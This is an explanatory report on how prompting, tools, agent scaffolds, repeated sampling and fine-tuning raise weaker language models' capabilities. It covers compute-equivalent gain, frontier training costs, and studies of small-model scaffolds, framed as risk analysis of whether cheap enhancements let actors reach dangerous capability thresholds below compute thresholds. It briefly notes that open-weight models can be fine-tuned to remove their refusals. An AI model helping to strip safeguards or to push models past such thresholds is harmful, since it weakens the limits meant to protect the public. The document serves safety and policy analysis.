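# How scaffolding, tools and inference compute raise weaker AI models toward dangerous capability

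## What makes a weaker model more capable after training

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves an AI model's performance after its main training run, at little extra cost. Examples include connecting a chatbot to a web browser, or running it fifty times on the same problem and keeping the best answer. These techniques matter for AI safety because very few companies can afford to train a frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given date), but a great many people can build around an existing model. If these techniques can raise an older or cheaper model to a dangerous level of ability, the cost of training does less to limit access to dangerous AI than it appears to.

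### Tokens, training and inference

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It operates on tokens, which are pieces of text, often a word or part of one. The function takes a sequence of tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the function again, repeating this thousands of times for a long answer.

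During training, the developer runs the model over a vast body of text and repeatedly adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. The arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes are the model's training compute. Running the finished model is called inference, and inference compute is what each use takes. The developer pays for training once, but inference costs money at every use, roughly in proportion to the tokens that go in and come out. Many business customers pay by the token, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains. The accounts of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show that it spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took $2.38 billion of that, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts training, research and internal use at $5.93 billion or more.

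Whoever runs a model can choose how much inference compute it uses, usually by setting a token budget, which is the most tokens the model may read and write in one attempt at a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, distinguishes between using tokens on one long attempt, with room to explore and correct mistakes, and using them on several shorter attempts, any of which might succeed. Tasks that take people longer need larger budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the budget at roughly thousands of tokens for work that a skilled person finishes in a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. AISI has checked this relationship only on hacking exercises and software engineering, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

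*GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that in early September 2026 OpenAI charged $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million tokens written for GPT-5.6 Sol, the less expensive of the two models. At those prices, an attempt that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 would cost $12, and reading a billion tokens would cost $4,000. OpenAI charges a tenth as much for input that repeats text the model has already processed.

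### Five kinds of enhancement

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted the techniques into five types: prompting, tool use, scaffolding, solution choice and data generation. To see how they differ, suppose an online shop displays the wrong delivery date for orders placed late at night, and the owner asks a language model to fix it.

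With the bare model, the owner pastes in the complaint and the page of code that seems to be at fault, and the model writes a corrected page in one attempt. It cannot open other files or run the shop's code. If the fault is in a time-zone setting in another file, the owner gets a plausible answer that doesn't fix it.

Prompting changes the model's input. For instance, the owner asks for a list of possible causes before any code, and includes an earlier repair as an example. Tool use lets the model write commands that other software carries out, such as commands to search the shop's files, run its code or look up documentation.

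Scaffolding is the program that connects these. A scaffold gives the model the task, picks out the command in its reply, executes the command, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. It repeats these steps, condensing the record when it grows too long, until the shop's automatic tests pass or the token budget runs out. Engineers call a model in such a loop an agent. The misplaced time-zone setting no longer makes the model fail, because the first attempted fix fails a test, the error message points to the other file, and the model opens that file in the next round.

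Solution choice means generating several answers and selecting one. Here the scaffold could attempt twenty separate repairs and keep one that passes the tests. The tests then act as a verifier, which is any test, program or judge that determines whether a proposed answer is correct. Data generation means producing examples to train the model on. Someone could collect the records of a thousand successful repairs and use them to fine-tune the model, which means giving it a short further round of training. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Tool use sometimes involves changing them too, when a developer trains the model to operate a particular tool, but an outsider can do a lot of prompting, scaffolding and selection without changing the weights.

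Two techniques that have become prominent since 2023 each fit more than one category in this scheme. Longer reasoning, in which a model writes out extensive working before it answers, began as a prompting technique, and developers now train models to do it. A symbolic engine, a program that derives or checks results by fixed rules, is a tool that can also serve as a verifier.

Epoch AI's summary of the 2023 study separates the one-time cost of adapting a model from the continuing cost of running it. For every technique surveyed, the one-time cost was less than 10% of the cost of the main training run, and often less than 0.1%. Most of the techniques did not change inference costs, but a few multiplied them by as much as a hundred. Twenty parallel repairs, for instance, cost about twenty times as much as one. Most of the techniques were estimated to improve performance more than a fivefold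 increase in training compute would. The next section examines that estimate.

### What "weaker" means, and how people get hold of a model

A weaker model is older, smaller or cheaper than the frontier models of its day, and may be only one of the three.

A model can count as weaker because it is older, smaller or cheaper to use than others. Age is the simplest case. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, but by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could have repeated a training run of GPT-4's size 23 times a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). A smaller model has fewer parameters, so it needs less memory and fewer operations per token and can run on more modest hardware. It may well be brand new. Cheaper models can also be recent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, cost $10 per million tokens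 read and $50 per million written, two and a half times the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol counts as weaker next to Astra, yet nothing like it was on sale in 2023.

A result obtained by scaffolding last year's flagship model is weak evidence about a model small enough to run on a laptop, even if papers describe both as "weaker models".

People can either download a model or use one through a paid interface. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users must find their own hardware, but they can fine-tune the model however they like, including to remove its refusals, and the developer can't monitor its use or take the copy back. With a paid interface, the weights stay on the provider's machines, and the customer sends and receives text. Customers don't need hardware to run the model, and they can still write prompts, attach tools, build a scaffold and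 sample many answers, but they can fine-tune the model only if the provider sells that service. The provider can also refuse requests, monitor traffic and close accounts, so a stronger model behind an interface may be less useful to a criminal than a weaker open-weight model.

### What a frontier training run costs

Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, has the best-documented cost of any recent single training run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which comes to $490 million at rental rates of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on the depreciation of purchased chips and the cost of electricity, gave the same total. This match adds only limited support because both calculations start from the same estimate of chip use, which Epoch derived partly from xAI's public statements,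 which Epoch describes as often vague.

GPT-6 Astra is newer, and its cost is less certain. OpenAI said it trained the model on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. That range is the result of multiplying 100,000 chips by 90 to 120 days and by a rental price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour, so it is only as reliable as those inputs. It is a fair working figure for the final training run of a frontier model in 2026. The cost of the most expensive run on record has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, according to Epoch data charted up to July 2026 in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

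The final training run is also only part of a developer's spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Developers must also pay researchers and engineers, whose salaries made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, according to an earlier study by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* records that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

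Denain and Wu convert compute into dollars with a formula that is useful well beyond their own question:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a real training run achieves, and Denain and Wu assume 0.15 to 0.35 for the main phase of training. At a utilisation of 0.25, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second needs about 11 million chip-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 an hour. Better chips, higher utilisation and lower rental prices all reduce that cost, so a run of fixed size gets cheaper over the years, even though the largest run of each year is increasingly expensive.

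Epoch AI counted five companies at the frontier of computing power at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). This group excludes publicly listed AI developers as well as criminals and hobbyists. Two Chinese examples, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on research computing over the year-long periods that Denain and Wu examined. Neither could have paid for one Grok 4 training run with its entire research computing budget for the year. Followers can spend less than leaders because they can skip experiments that the leaders have already run. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this with more than 13 million exchanges drawn from Claude. Denain and Wu looked for signs of these savings in the spending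 of the three companies they studied and found the evidence inconclusive.

Enhancing a trained model usually costs far less than training it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training run. One percent is still $4.9 million for Grok 4, but only $220,000 for the $22 million run in the example. A scaffold that doesn't change the weights may cost little more than a programmer's time and the tokens it uses.

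### The argument in four links

Davidson and colleagues concluded from these costs that a wide range of actors could enhance frontier models, so supervising the few companies that train them may not be enough. This report examines a further argument, that enhancement and falling running costs let people who could never pay for frontier training bring weaker models up to capability thresholds. These are the levels of dangerous ability at which developers or governments require stronger safeguards. They would do so without coming near a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. The argument concerns catastrophes caused by cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that operate and spread without human control.

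For the conclusion to follow, four things have to be true together.

1. The enhancement must raise the weaker model. A scaffold that returns error messages is of no help to a model that cannot make use of them, and a gain measured on a frontier model may shrink or vanish on a small one.
2. The actor must be able to obtain the model and run it in its enhanced form. That takes weights or an account, hardware or money for tokens, and the skill to put the parts together.
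3. The gain must hold on the tasks that matter for catastrophe. The delivery-date repair came with automatic tests that gave a verdict within seconds. A harmful project may offer no such check, or only a slow and costly one.
4. The remaining steps to harm must not stop the actor. A correct answer on a screen is some distance from a working weapon or a successful intrusion, and materials, laboratory skill, time, defenders and the police may all stand in between.

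The conclusion is weaker if any of the four links fails, however strong the others are. If each link held with a probability of 0.8, independently of the rest, all four would hold with a probability of about 0.41. In real cases the links are not independent, since an organisation with the money to run a model at length probably also has people who can act on the results. A link may also hold for a well-funded group but not for a lone individual, or for attacks on software, where a program can test each attempt, but not for laboratory work.

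## Measuring enhancements by compute-equivalent gain

Different enhancements improve different abilities, which makes them hard to compare. A verifier and a web browser might each add 10 points, one on a set of maths problems and the other on a general knowledge quiz, but the scores alone don't show which improvement is larger. Davidson and colleagues proposed converting both into a single unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

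Suppose a developer trains a family of models by the same method but with different amounts of compute. Let P(C) be the score that a model trained with compute C gets on some benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems. Now take the model trained with C₀, add the enhancement, and call its new score P\*. Somewhere along the curve there may be an amount of compute C\* at which a model without the enhancement would get the same score, so that P(C\*) = P\*. Then

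gain = C\* ÷ C₀

As an invented example, say a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40% on a benchmark, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points. A scaffold raises the model's score to 55%. Without the scaffold, the developer would need 10²⁵ FLOP to get 55%, so the gain is 10. When scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as they do here, the calculation becomes

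gain = 10^(points added ÷ points per tenfold increase in compute)

A scaffold that added only 9 points would have a gain of 10^(9/15), or about 4. The gain depends on the benchmark as well as the scaffold. If each tenfold increase in compute added only 5 points, the original 15-point improvement would be a gain of 1,000, even though the enhanced model would solve the same number of problems.

The same improvement in score can correspond to very different gains, because real curves are not straight. In Epoch AI's data on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP do little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If we simplify this to a flat line followed by a straight slope, an enhancement that adds 6 points to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a gain of about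 3. The same 6 points added to a model trained with 10²² FLOP would be a gain of about 300, because the developer would have to increase compute a hundredfold before scores started to rise.

### How the first estimates were made

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain. In one case, researchers had trained a verifier to rate solutions to school maths problems. A 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 generated 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. It beat a 175-billion-parameter version that had been fine-tuned on the same problems but had no verifier. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain is more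 than 26.

Where they found no such pair, they sometimes estimated the gain from how steeply scores rose with training compute. For example, a verifier trained on human judgements of each step in a solution, not just on whether the final answer was right, added 8 points on a maths benchmark. A model with 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher than the smaller one. Assuming that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the verifier's compute-equivalent gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

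When a benchmark had several pairs of models, they normally kept the pair with the highest ratio. This is reasonable for lower bounds, but when the gain varies with model size, it also selects the size where the enhancement works best. The table lists some of their estimates.

| Enhancement | Type | Gain | Benchmark | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Inference cost (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
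| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Tool use | over 20 | Facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |
| Writing out reasoning before the answer (chain of thought) | Prompting | over 9 | Several reasoning tests | none | 10 |
| Agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | Scaffolding | over 10 | Short programming problems | none | about 80 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Solution choice | over 26 | School maths problems | about 0.05% | 200 |
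| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations (Orca) | Data generation | about 10 | A range of tests | about 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | Data generation | about 5; over 67 | Science; harder maths | about 10% | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues' best-known result is that some enhancements are worth 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost. That 1% covers only the one-time cost, not inference, and both data-generation methods in the table exceed it. Someone can easily afford to pay 200 times the usual price of a query for a single answer, but perhaps not for a million.

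### Reasoning models and other measurements since 2023

The most important enhancement since that survey is training models to reason at length, which developers do by reinforcement learning. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in 2024. The following year, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the gain by comparing o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The estimate was about 9 times as much on GPQA Diamond, and on the order of 10 times as much on both the hardest problems in MATH, a set of school competition questions, and a mock version of the AIME, an American maths competition.

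Epoch AI found similar gains for Anthropic's models, on the assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Roughly half of the improvement came from the training and half from letting the model write more before it answered. Since gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3 from each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20, so the tenfold figure applies only at a particular token budget. (A later section covers how far tokens can replace training compute.)

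These numbers are rough because OpenAI and Anthropic have not confirmed which models were built on which, and the curves are based on few data points. The gain also varies by task. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch checked, and little on GeoBench, which involves working out where a photograph was taken. Epoch suspects that reasoning helps most where a program can easily check the answer, as in maths, because developers can then train on a clear signal. Most benchmarks consist of such questions, so their average improvement probably overstates the gain on work that is harder to check.

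METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, measured gains more directly by running agents built on several versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through a mixed set of moderately easy tasks. OpenAI's own post-training of GPT-4 raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues had estimated that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so this too looks like a compute-equivalent gain of around 10, although OpenAI has published neither model's training compute. METR then tried to improve the agents itself, but better prompts, better tools and more inference compute had a smaller effect. Its efforts were modest, though they are the kind of work an outsider can do, and most of the improvement it measured came from OpenAI's post-training.

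Scaffolds have become much more complex since 2023, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues point out, but a more complex scaffold is not necessarily better. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial coding scaffolds with METR's own defaults, one of which is a simple agent loop. METR measured the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete half the time. Claude Code did no better than the defaults with Claude Opus 4.5, and neither did Codex with GPT-5. An enhancement's gain therefore depends on the baseline it is compared with, and a scaffold that far outperforms a bare model may do no better than a simple agent loop.

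### Where the measure breaks down

An enhancement's gain can vary widely between tasks. Toolformer's gain was more than 20 on factual questions and more than 7 on another set of question-answering benchmarks, but about 1 on translation, even though the model had access to a translation system.

The estimated gain also depends on the unenhanced models used for comparison. Davidson and colleagues based their main estimate for chain of thought on Google's PaLM models. The largest of these was trained on too little text for its size, so its extra compute improved performance less than it should have, which inflated the estimate. When they repeated the calculation on eight benchmarks with models that were probably better trained, seven of the gains were between 1.2 and 2. The tasks were also less mathematical, which explains part of the drop from the main estimate. Chain of thought helped most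 on the eighth benchmark, but the calculated gain there was 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute. This happened because the larger of the two unenhanced models scored lower than the smaller one, so the fitted curve sloped downwards and a better score corresponded to less compute.

A gain measured on a large model can't simply be applied to a smaller, weaker one. Chain of thought usually helps large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools. Gains from improvements to training can also depend on scale. A 2026 Epoch AI essay on software progress describes an experiment in which a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

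When the gain changes with model size, the way we define it also matters. It can be defined as how much more compute an unenhanced model would need to match an enhanced one, or as how much less compute a developer could use and still reach a given score with the enhancement. Davidson and colleagues use the first definition, but note that the second is equally valid and can give a different number. The second is more relevant to capability thresholds, where we want to know how small a model could reach a fixed level of ability.

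Sometimes C\* doesn't exist. A bare language model can't browse the web or run code, however much compute went into its training, so it has no score to compare with an agent's. Even where a score exists, the curve may have to be extrapolated too far beyond the data. Fitting a straight line to the PaLM scores on MATH gave a gain of 1.2 million for Minerva's fine-tuning combined with majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits the most common answer. Davidson and colleagues considered some of the values fitted this way implausibly high. Epoch AI adds that the world may not have enough text for the training runs that very large gains imply.

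This problem also has a theoretical version. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether student models could match, without a scaffold, what a teacher model could do with one. Students of the same size as the teacher fell short, while larger students, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also gives a proof about scaffolds that carry out a search, such as looking for a route through a network. The proof assumes that some search problems cannot be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. If so, a scaffold can solve problems that are beyond the whole class of models that reason only briefly. The gain would then be infinite if the developer could only train models within that class more, but large and finite if the developer could also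 use compute to let the model reason for longer.

### Forecasting the effect of many enhancements

Anyone who releases a model's weights needs to know how capable it could become as people invent new enhancements for it. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos took up this problem in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, written for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier models. They wanted to forecast how a fixed model's abilities would rise over the following years.

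Davidson and colleagues suspected that enhancements used together are worth much less than the product of their separate gains, since two enhancements may fix the same weakness. Three enhancements with gains of 10, for example, would then be worth much less than a thousandfold increase in training compute. But very few studies had tested enhancements both separately and together. Lifland and colleagues found one exception to the expected pattern on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of research. They estimated a gain of about 4 for a simple agent loop called ReAct and about 400 for LATS. The two combined had an estimated gain of about 1,800, slightly more than the product of 1,600. All three estimates assume that a 15-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 represents ten times the compute, and that scores keep rising at the same rate well beyond that difference.

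With so little evidence, the SaferAI team had to guess how well enhancements combine. They first adjusted each published gain to an imaginary "average task". WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to use a web browser, had a gain of roughly 20 on question answering, which they reduced to 8 because browsing would help less on other tasks. They then gave each new enhancement an exponent reflecting how much it added to earlier ones of the same type. A text-retrieval system with a gain of 2 got an exponent of 0.2 because it was similar to WebGPT, so it raised the total gain for tools from 8 to only about 9 (8 × 2^0.2).

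Finally, they combined the totals for the five types. With the totals ranked from largest to smallest as G₀ to G₄, the formula was

total gain = G₀ × G₁^M × G₂^(M²) × G₃^(M³) × G₄^(M⁴)

M is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each further type contributes. If M is 0, only the largest total counts, and if M is 1, all five multiply in full. The team chose 0.6, partly by intuition, and with that value the total gain grew about tenfold per year. Values of M from 0.3 to 0.8 gave growth of 4 to 40 times per year.

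The totals vary even more. By October 2023 the team's figures for the five types were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. With these figures, the formula gives a total gain of about 1,200 when M is 0.3, about 45,000 when it is 0.6, and about 2.4 million when it is 0.8. For comparison, the team thought it practically impossible for enhancements to bring GPT-2, a small model from 2019, up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming, and estimated that they could give it a gain of less than 10,000 there.

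Lifland and colleagues concluded that the data were insufficient and asked readers not to take the tenfold rate too seriously. Besides relying on guesses about how enhancements combine, their trend mixed better techniques with greater spending on inference. They also had no results from applying successive enhancements to the same model, which matters because an enhancement that helps one model may help the next one less. OpenAI, for instance, had said that fine-tuning helped GPT-4 less than it helped GPT-3.5. Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a later collection of notes, gives the tenfold figure with the advice to take it "very lightly".

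The gap in the data is widest for dangerous capabilities. The SaferAI estimates came from benchmarks in maths, programming, question answering and similar subjects, and the "average task" was an average over these. An assessor can't work out from a released model's expected improvement in school maths whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The team therefore recommended testing combinations of enhancements directly on benchmarks of dangerous capabilities. They also recommended reporting the scores themselves, because the conversion into training compute becomes hard to interpret over long periods. Two years later, Epoch AI still found too little public data on post-training compute to establish a trend. It listed only three estimates of post-training gains: the 2023 survey's, Epoch's own tenfold figure for reasoning models, and an informal estimate of threefold per year from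 Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

### Why a gain of 10 is not ten times the training

The LATS result shows that a gain on one benchmark is weak evidence about a model's other abilities. HumanEval consists of short programming problems. In figures compiled by Lifland and colleagues, GPT-3.5 solved 48% of them unaided and 87% with LATS. Unaided GPT-4 scored between 67% and 87% in four different papers, with an average of 79%. LATS therefore raised GPT-3.5 to GPT-4's level or slightly above it on this benchmark, but used about 168 times the usual inference compute. The LATS team confirmed that figure, which is twice the earlier estimate in the table.

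Training a better model improved many skills besides programming. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams taken by people. GPT-4 scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on the American law school admission test, 1.0 higher on the quantitative part of the graduate school admission test, and 1.4 higher on the verbal part. A median candidate who improved by one standard deviation would overtake about a third of all candidates. Redwood speculates that ten times the effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, raises a model by slightly more than one standard deviation among the members of a profession.

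LATS works on programming problems by writing code, running it and using the results to guide the next attempt. Answers to a law exam can't be tested by running them, so the HumanEval score is no reason to expect GPT-3.5 with LATS to match GPT-4 on such an exam. Anyone with access to GPT-4 can also use LATS with it, and GPT-4 with LATS solved 94% of the HumanEval problems.

A narrow gain can still be dangerous, because someone planning a single kind of attack needs a model to be good only at the tasks involved. Davidson and colleagues give the example of an agent, built from several copies of GPT-4, that carried out chemical syntheses. It could search the web, read equipment manuals and control a laboratory robot.

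## Agent scaffolds

The chemistry agent depended on its scaffold because a language model retains nothing between calls. It works only from the text in its context window, which is limited in size. A scaffold therefore affects performance mainly by determining what goes into that window and what happens to the model's output.

### The loop and its repairs

Suppose someone wants an agent to find last month's electricity bill in their email and request half the amount from a flatmate through a payment app. A simple loop works like this:

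1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the request, a list of available commands and a record of the steps so far, which is empty at the start.
2. The model writes a short plan and one command, such as a search of the inbox for "electricity".
3. The scaffold picks out the command and executes it.
4. The scaffold adds the command and its result to the record. The result may be a list of emails, or an error message because the search also needs a date range.
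5. The scaffold runs the model again on the longer record. It continues until the model writes a command that marks the task as finished, or the token budget runs out.

*Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) describes how this loop often breaks down with a small model. The model calls a function without looking up its documentation, gets the name of an input wrong, receives an error and guesses again several times. Each guess lengthens the record, until the access code from an earlier login no longer fits in the context window. The model then logs in again, which makes the record even longer.

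More elaborate scaffolds add parts to prevent such failures. One is a planning role, an extra call to the model that produces only a strategy before the model acts. This helps a model that would otherwise act on the first idea it generates. Before every action, METR's Triframe scaffold has one copy of the model advise on strategy, several copies each propose an action, and several more compare the proposals. Triframe then executes only the highest-rated one.

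Some scaffolds use summaries to work within the limited context window. When the record of the model's work grows too long, a crude scaffold deletes the oldest part, including any access code or discovery in it. A better one has the model condense the record. The summary must preserve some details exactly, since an access code with one wrong character is useless.

Error checks catch mistakes before they affect later steps. This matters more in long tasks, where errors accumulate. The check can be an automatic test or another call to the model with the relevant documentation added to the prompt.

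Sub-agents are additional copies of the model that each handle one part of the task in a fresh context window. Claude Code, for example, can start sub-agents to search a codebase or plan the next steps. If a sub-agent returns only its answer, the hundreds of lines it searched don't take up space in the main agent's context window.

### One small model in three roles

McClendon and colleagues tested some of these repairs on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, using a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. They used the AppWorld benchmark, which simulates nine connected apps with 457 functions that an agent can call. They left the model's weights unchanged and used it in three roles. The main agent wrote code for the next step. A summariser condensed the record once it passed about 6,000 tokens, and had to copy access codes and earlier results word for word. A corrector revised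 the agent's code before it ran. The corrector received the code, the documentation and any recent error, but not the record, so that mistakes in the record could not affect its corrections.

At full numerical precision, the scaffold raised the number of tasks solved from 9 to 15 out of 168 (5.4% to 8.9%). In a compressed version of the model, which leaves room for a longer context window, the number rose from 5 to 10 (3.0% to 5.9%). McClendon and colleagues call this roughly doubling performance, though the full-precision gain is closer to two-thirds. With or without the scaffold, the full-precision model solved only tasks in the easiest of three difficulty levels.

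The researchers ran the compressed model with the corrector alone to separate the effects of the parts. It solved 8 tasks this way, and 10 when the summariser was added. These numbers are too small to establish how much each part contributes. On the hardest tasks, the corrector could do harm because it didn't have the record and sometimes filled in made-up access codes.

McClendon and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the compressed model's failures. Failures from wrong function inputs fell from 29 to 15, as expected, since the corrector had access to the documentation. Login failures fell only from 46 to 43, even though preserving access codes was one of the summariser's main purposes. Planning errors rose from 43 to 54. They attribute this rise to the scaffold removing mechanical errors that had been hiding the model's poor planning.

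With the scaffold, Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-Coder 33B, an older model four times its size, which had scored 7.1% without the scaffold. The difference is about three tasks and is not statistically significant. Llama 3 70B had scored 20.8% and GPT-4o 48.8%. The scaffold closed about 8% of the gap between Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o.

Even the starting score is uncertain. McClendon and colleagues cite another team that measured an average success rate of 15% for Qwen3-8B without added memory. They attribute the difference from their own score to the other team's protocol of making four attempts at each task. But averaging over four attempts doesn't raise the expected score, so other differences in the set-up probably explain much of the gap. Those differences had a larger effect than the three-role scaffold.

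### Scaffolds written by a stronger model

People who can't design a good scaffold could have a stronger model write one. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, with GPT-5.4-mini as the weaker model. The questions came from four benchmarks about what people in a story believe or want, such as where someone will look for keys that were moved while she was out. Each stronger model received 195 questions with answers and wrote a scaffold, testing and revising it as it went. The researchers then ran the finished scaffolds on 3,900 questions.

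GPT-5.4-mini scored 49% without a scaffold and averaged 76% across 57 runs with one. The best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5, raised its score to 91%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without one, so on these benchmarks a good scaffold helped more than switching to the larger model.

Much of the improvement, however, came from bypassing the weaker model. In the best run, ordinary code answered 86% of the questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. In another run, code written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered nearly every question and scored 88%. The builders had found patterns in the questions and turned them into rules. Such a program is useful and costs almost nothing to run, but its score mostly reflects the builder's ability. The builders also had an answer key for part of the benchmark, which nobody has for a new kind of project.

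Only the questions that the builders could not easily reduce to rules remained difficult. Across the eight best scaffolds, accuracy was 99.9% on questions about where an object really was, but only 70% on questions with four layers of belief (what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks, and so on). It was 68% on one type of question about inferring a person's goal from their actions.

A stronger builder helped but was not essential. GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 points from scaffolds it wrote for itself, compared with averages of 27 to 31 points from scaffolds other models wrote on the same coding platforms. When Qian and colleagues tested the scaffolds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, its average score rose from 76% to 87%, but its score fell in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark. They found that models gained most where they had the most room to improve. This is partly because a model that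 already scores 98% can gain at most two points.

### Better structure or more computation

Planners, correctors and raters all require extra calls to the model, so a scaffold's gain may come from the extra computation rather than from how the scaffold organises it. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports scores and costs for four versions of an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. One test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

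The basic agent's prompt included an instruction to keep working until the task was done. The second version changed only that instruction, telling the model to stop and report when it was unsure how to proceed. A script then sent the model a reminder of the goal and an instruction to continue, but no advice. In the third version, the script also restarted lost games, which the model had previously done itself. The fourth was a separate agent designed for ARC-AGI-3, which organised its records by level and had to keep a written description of how each game worked.

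The table shows each version's score, with its token use in millions in brackets. Each input token counts as a fraction of an output token because input tokens are cheaper.

| Agent | GPT-5.5, high effort | GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 27.6% (9.4) | 50.5% (16.1) | 70.8% (16.3) | 89.6% (15.3) |
| Stop and report | 34.9% (14.2) | 52.4% (20.2) | 77.3% (16.6) | 91.0% (18.0) |
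| Scripted restarts | 45.9% (42.2) | 61.4% (45.5) | 84.6% (18.4) | 93.3% (18.9) |
| Specialised | 53.2% (64.1) | 71.1% (63.6) | 92.2% (27.0) | 97.9% (26.3) |

With the specialised scaffold, GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort matched the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with the basic agent, but at almost four times the token cost. At high effort, the scaffold nearly doubled GPT-5.5's score for about seven times the cost. Raising the basic agent's effort setting instead improved the score almost as much, at a quarter of the scaffold's cost.

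In every column, the scores and costs rise in the same order. The extra computation may have produced the higher scores, or the higher scores may have raised the costs, because an agent that reaches more levels plays for longer and uses more tokens. Rodionov concludes that the experiments can't separate the two explanations. The change of instruction also helped in most tests on a set of mazes. It made little difference on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, where the changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

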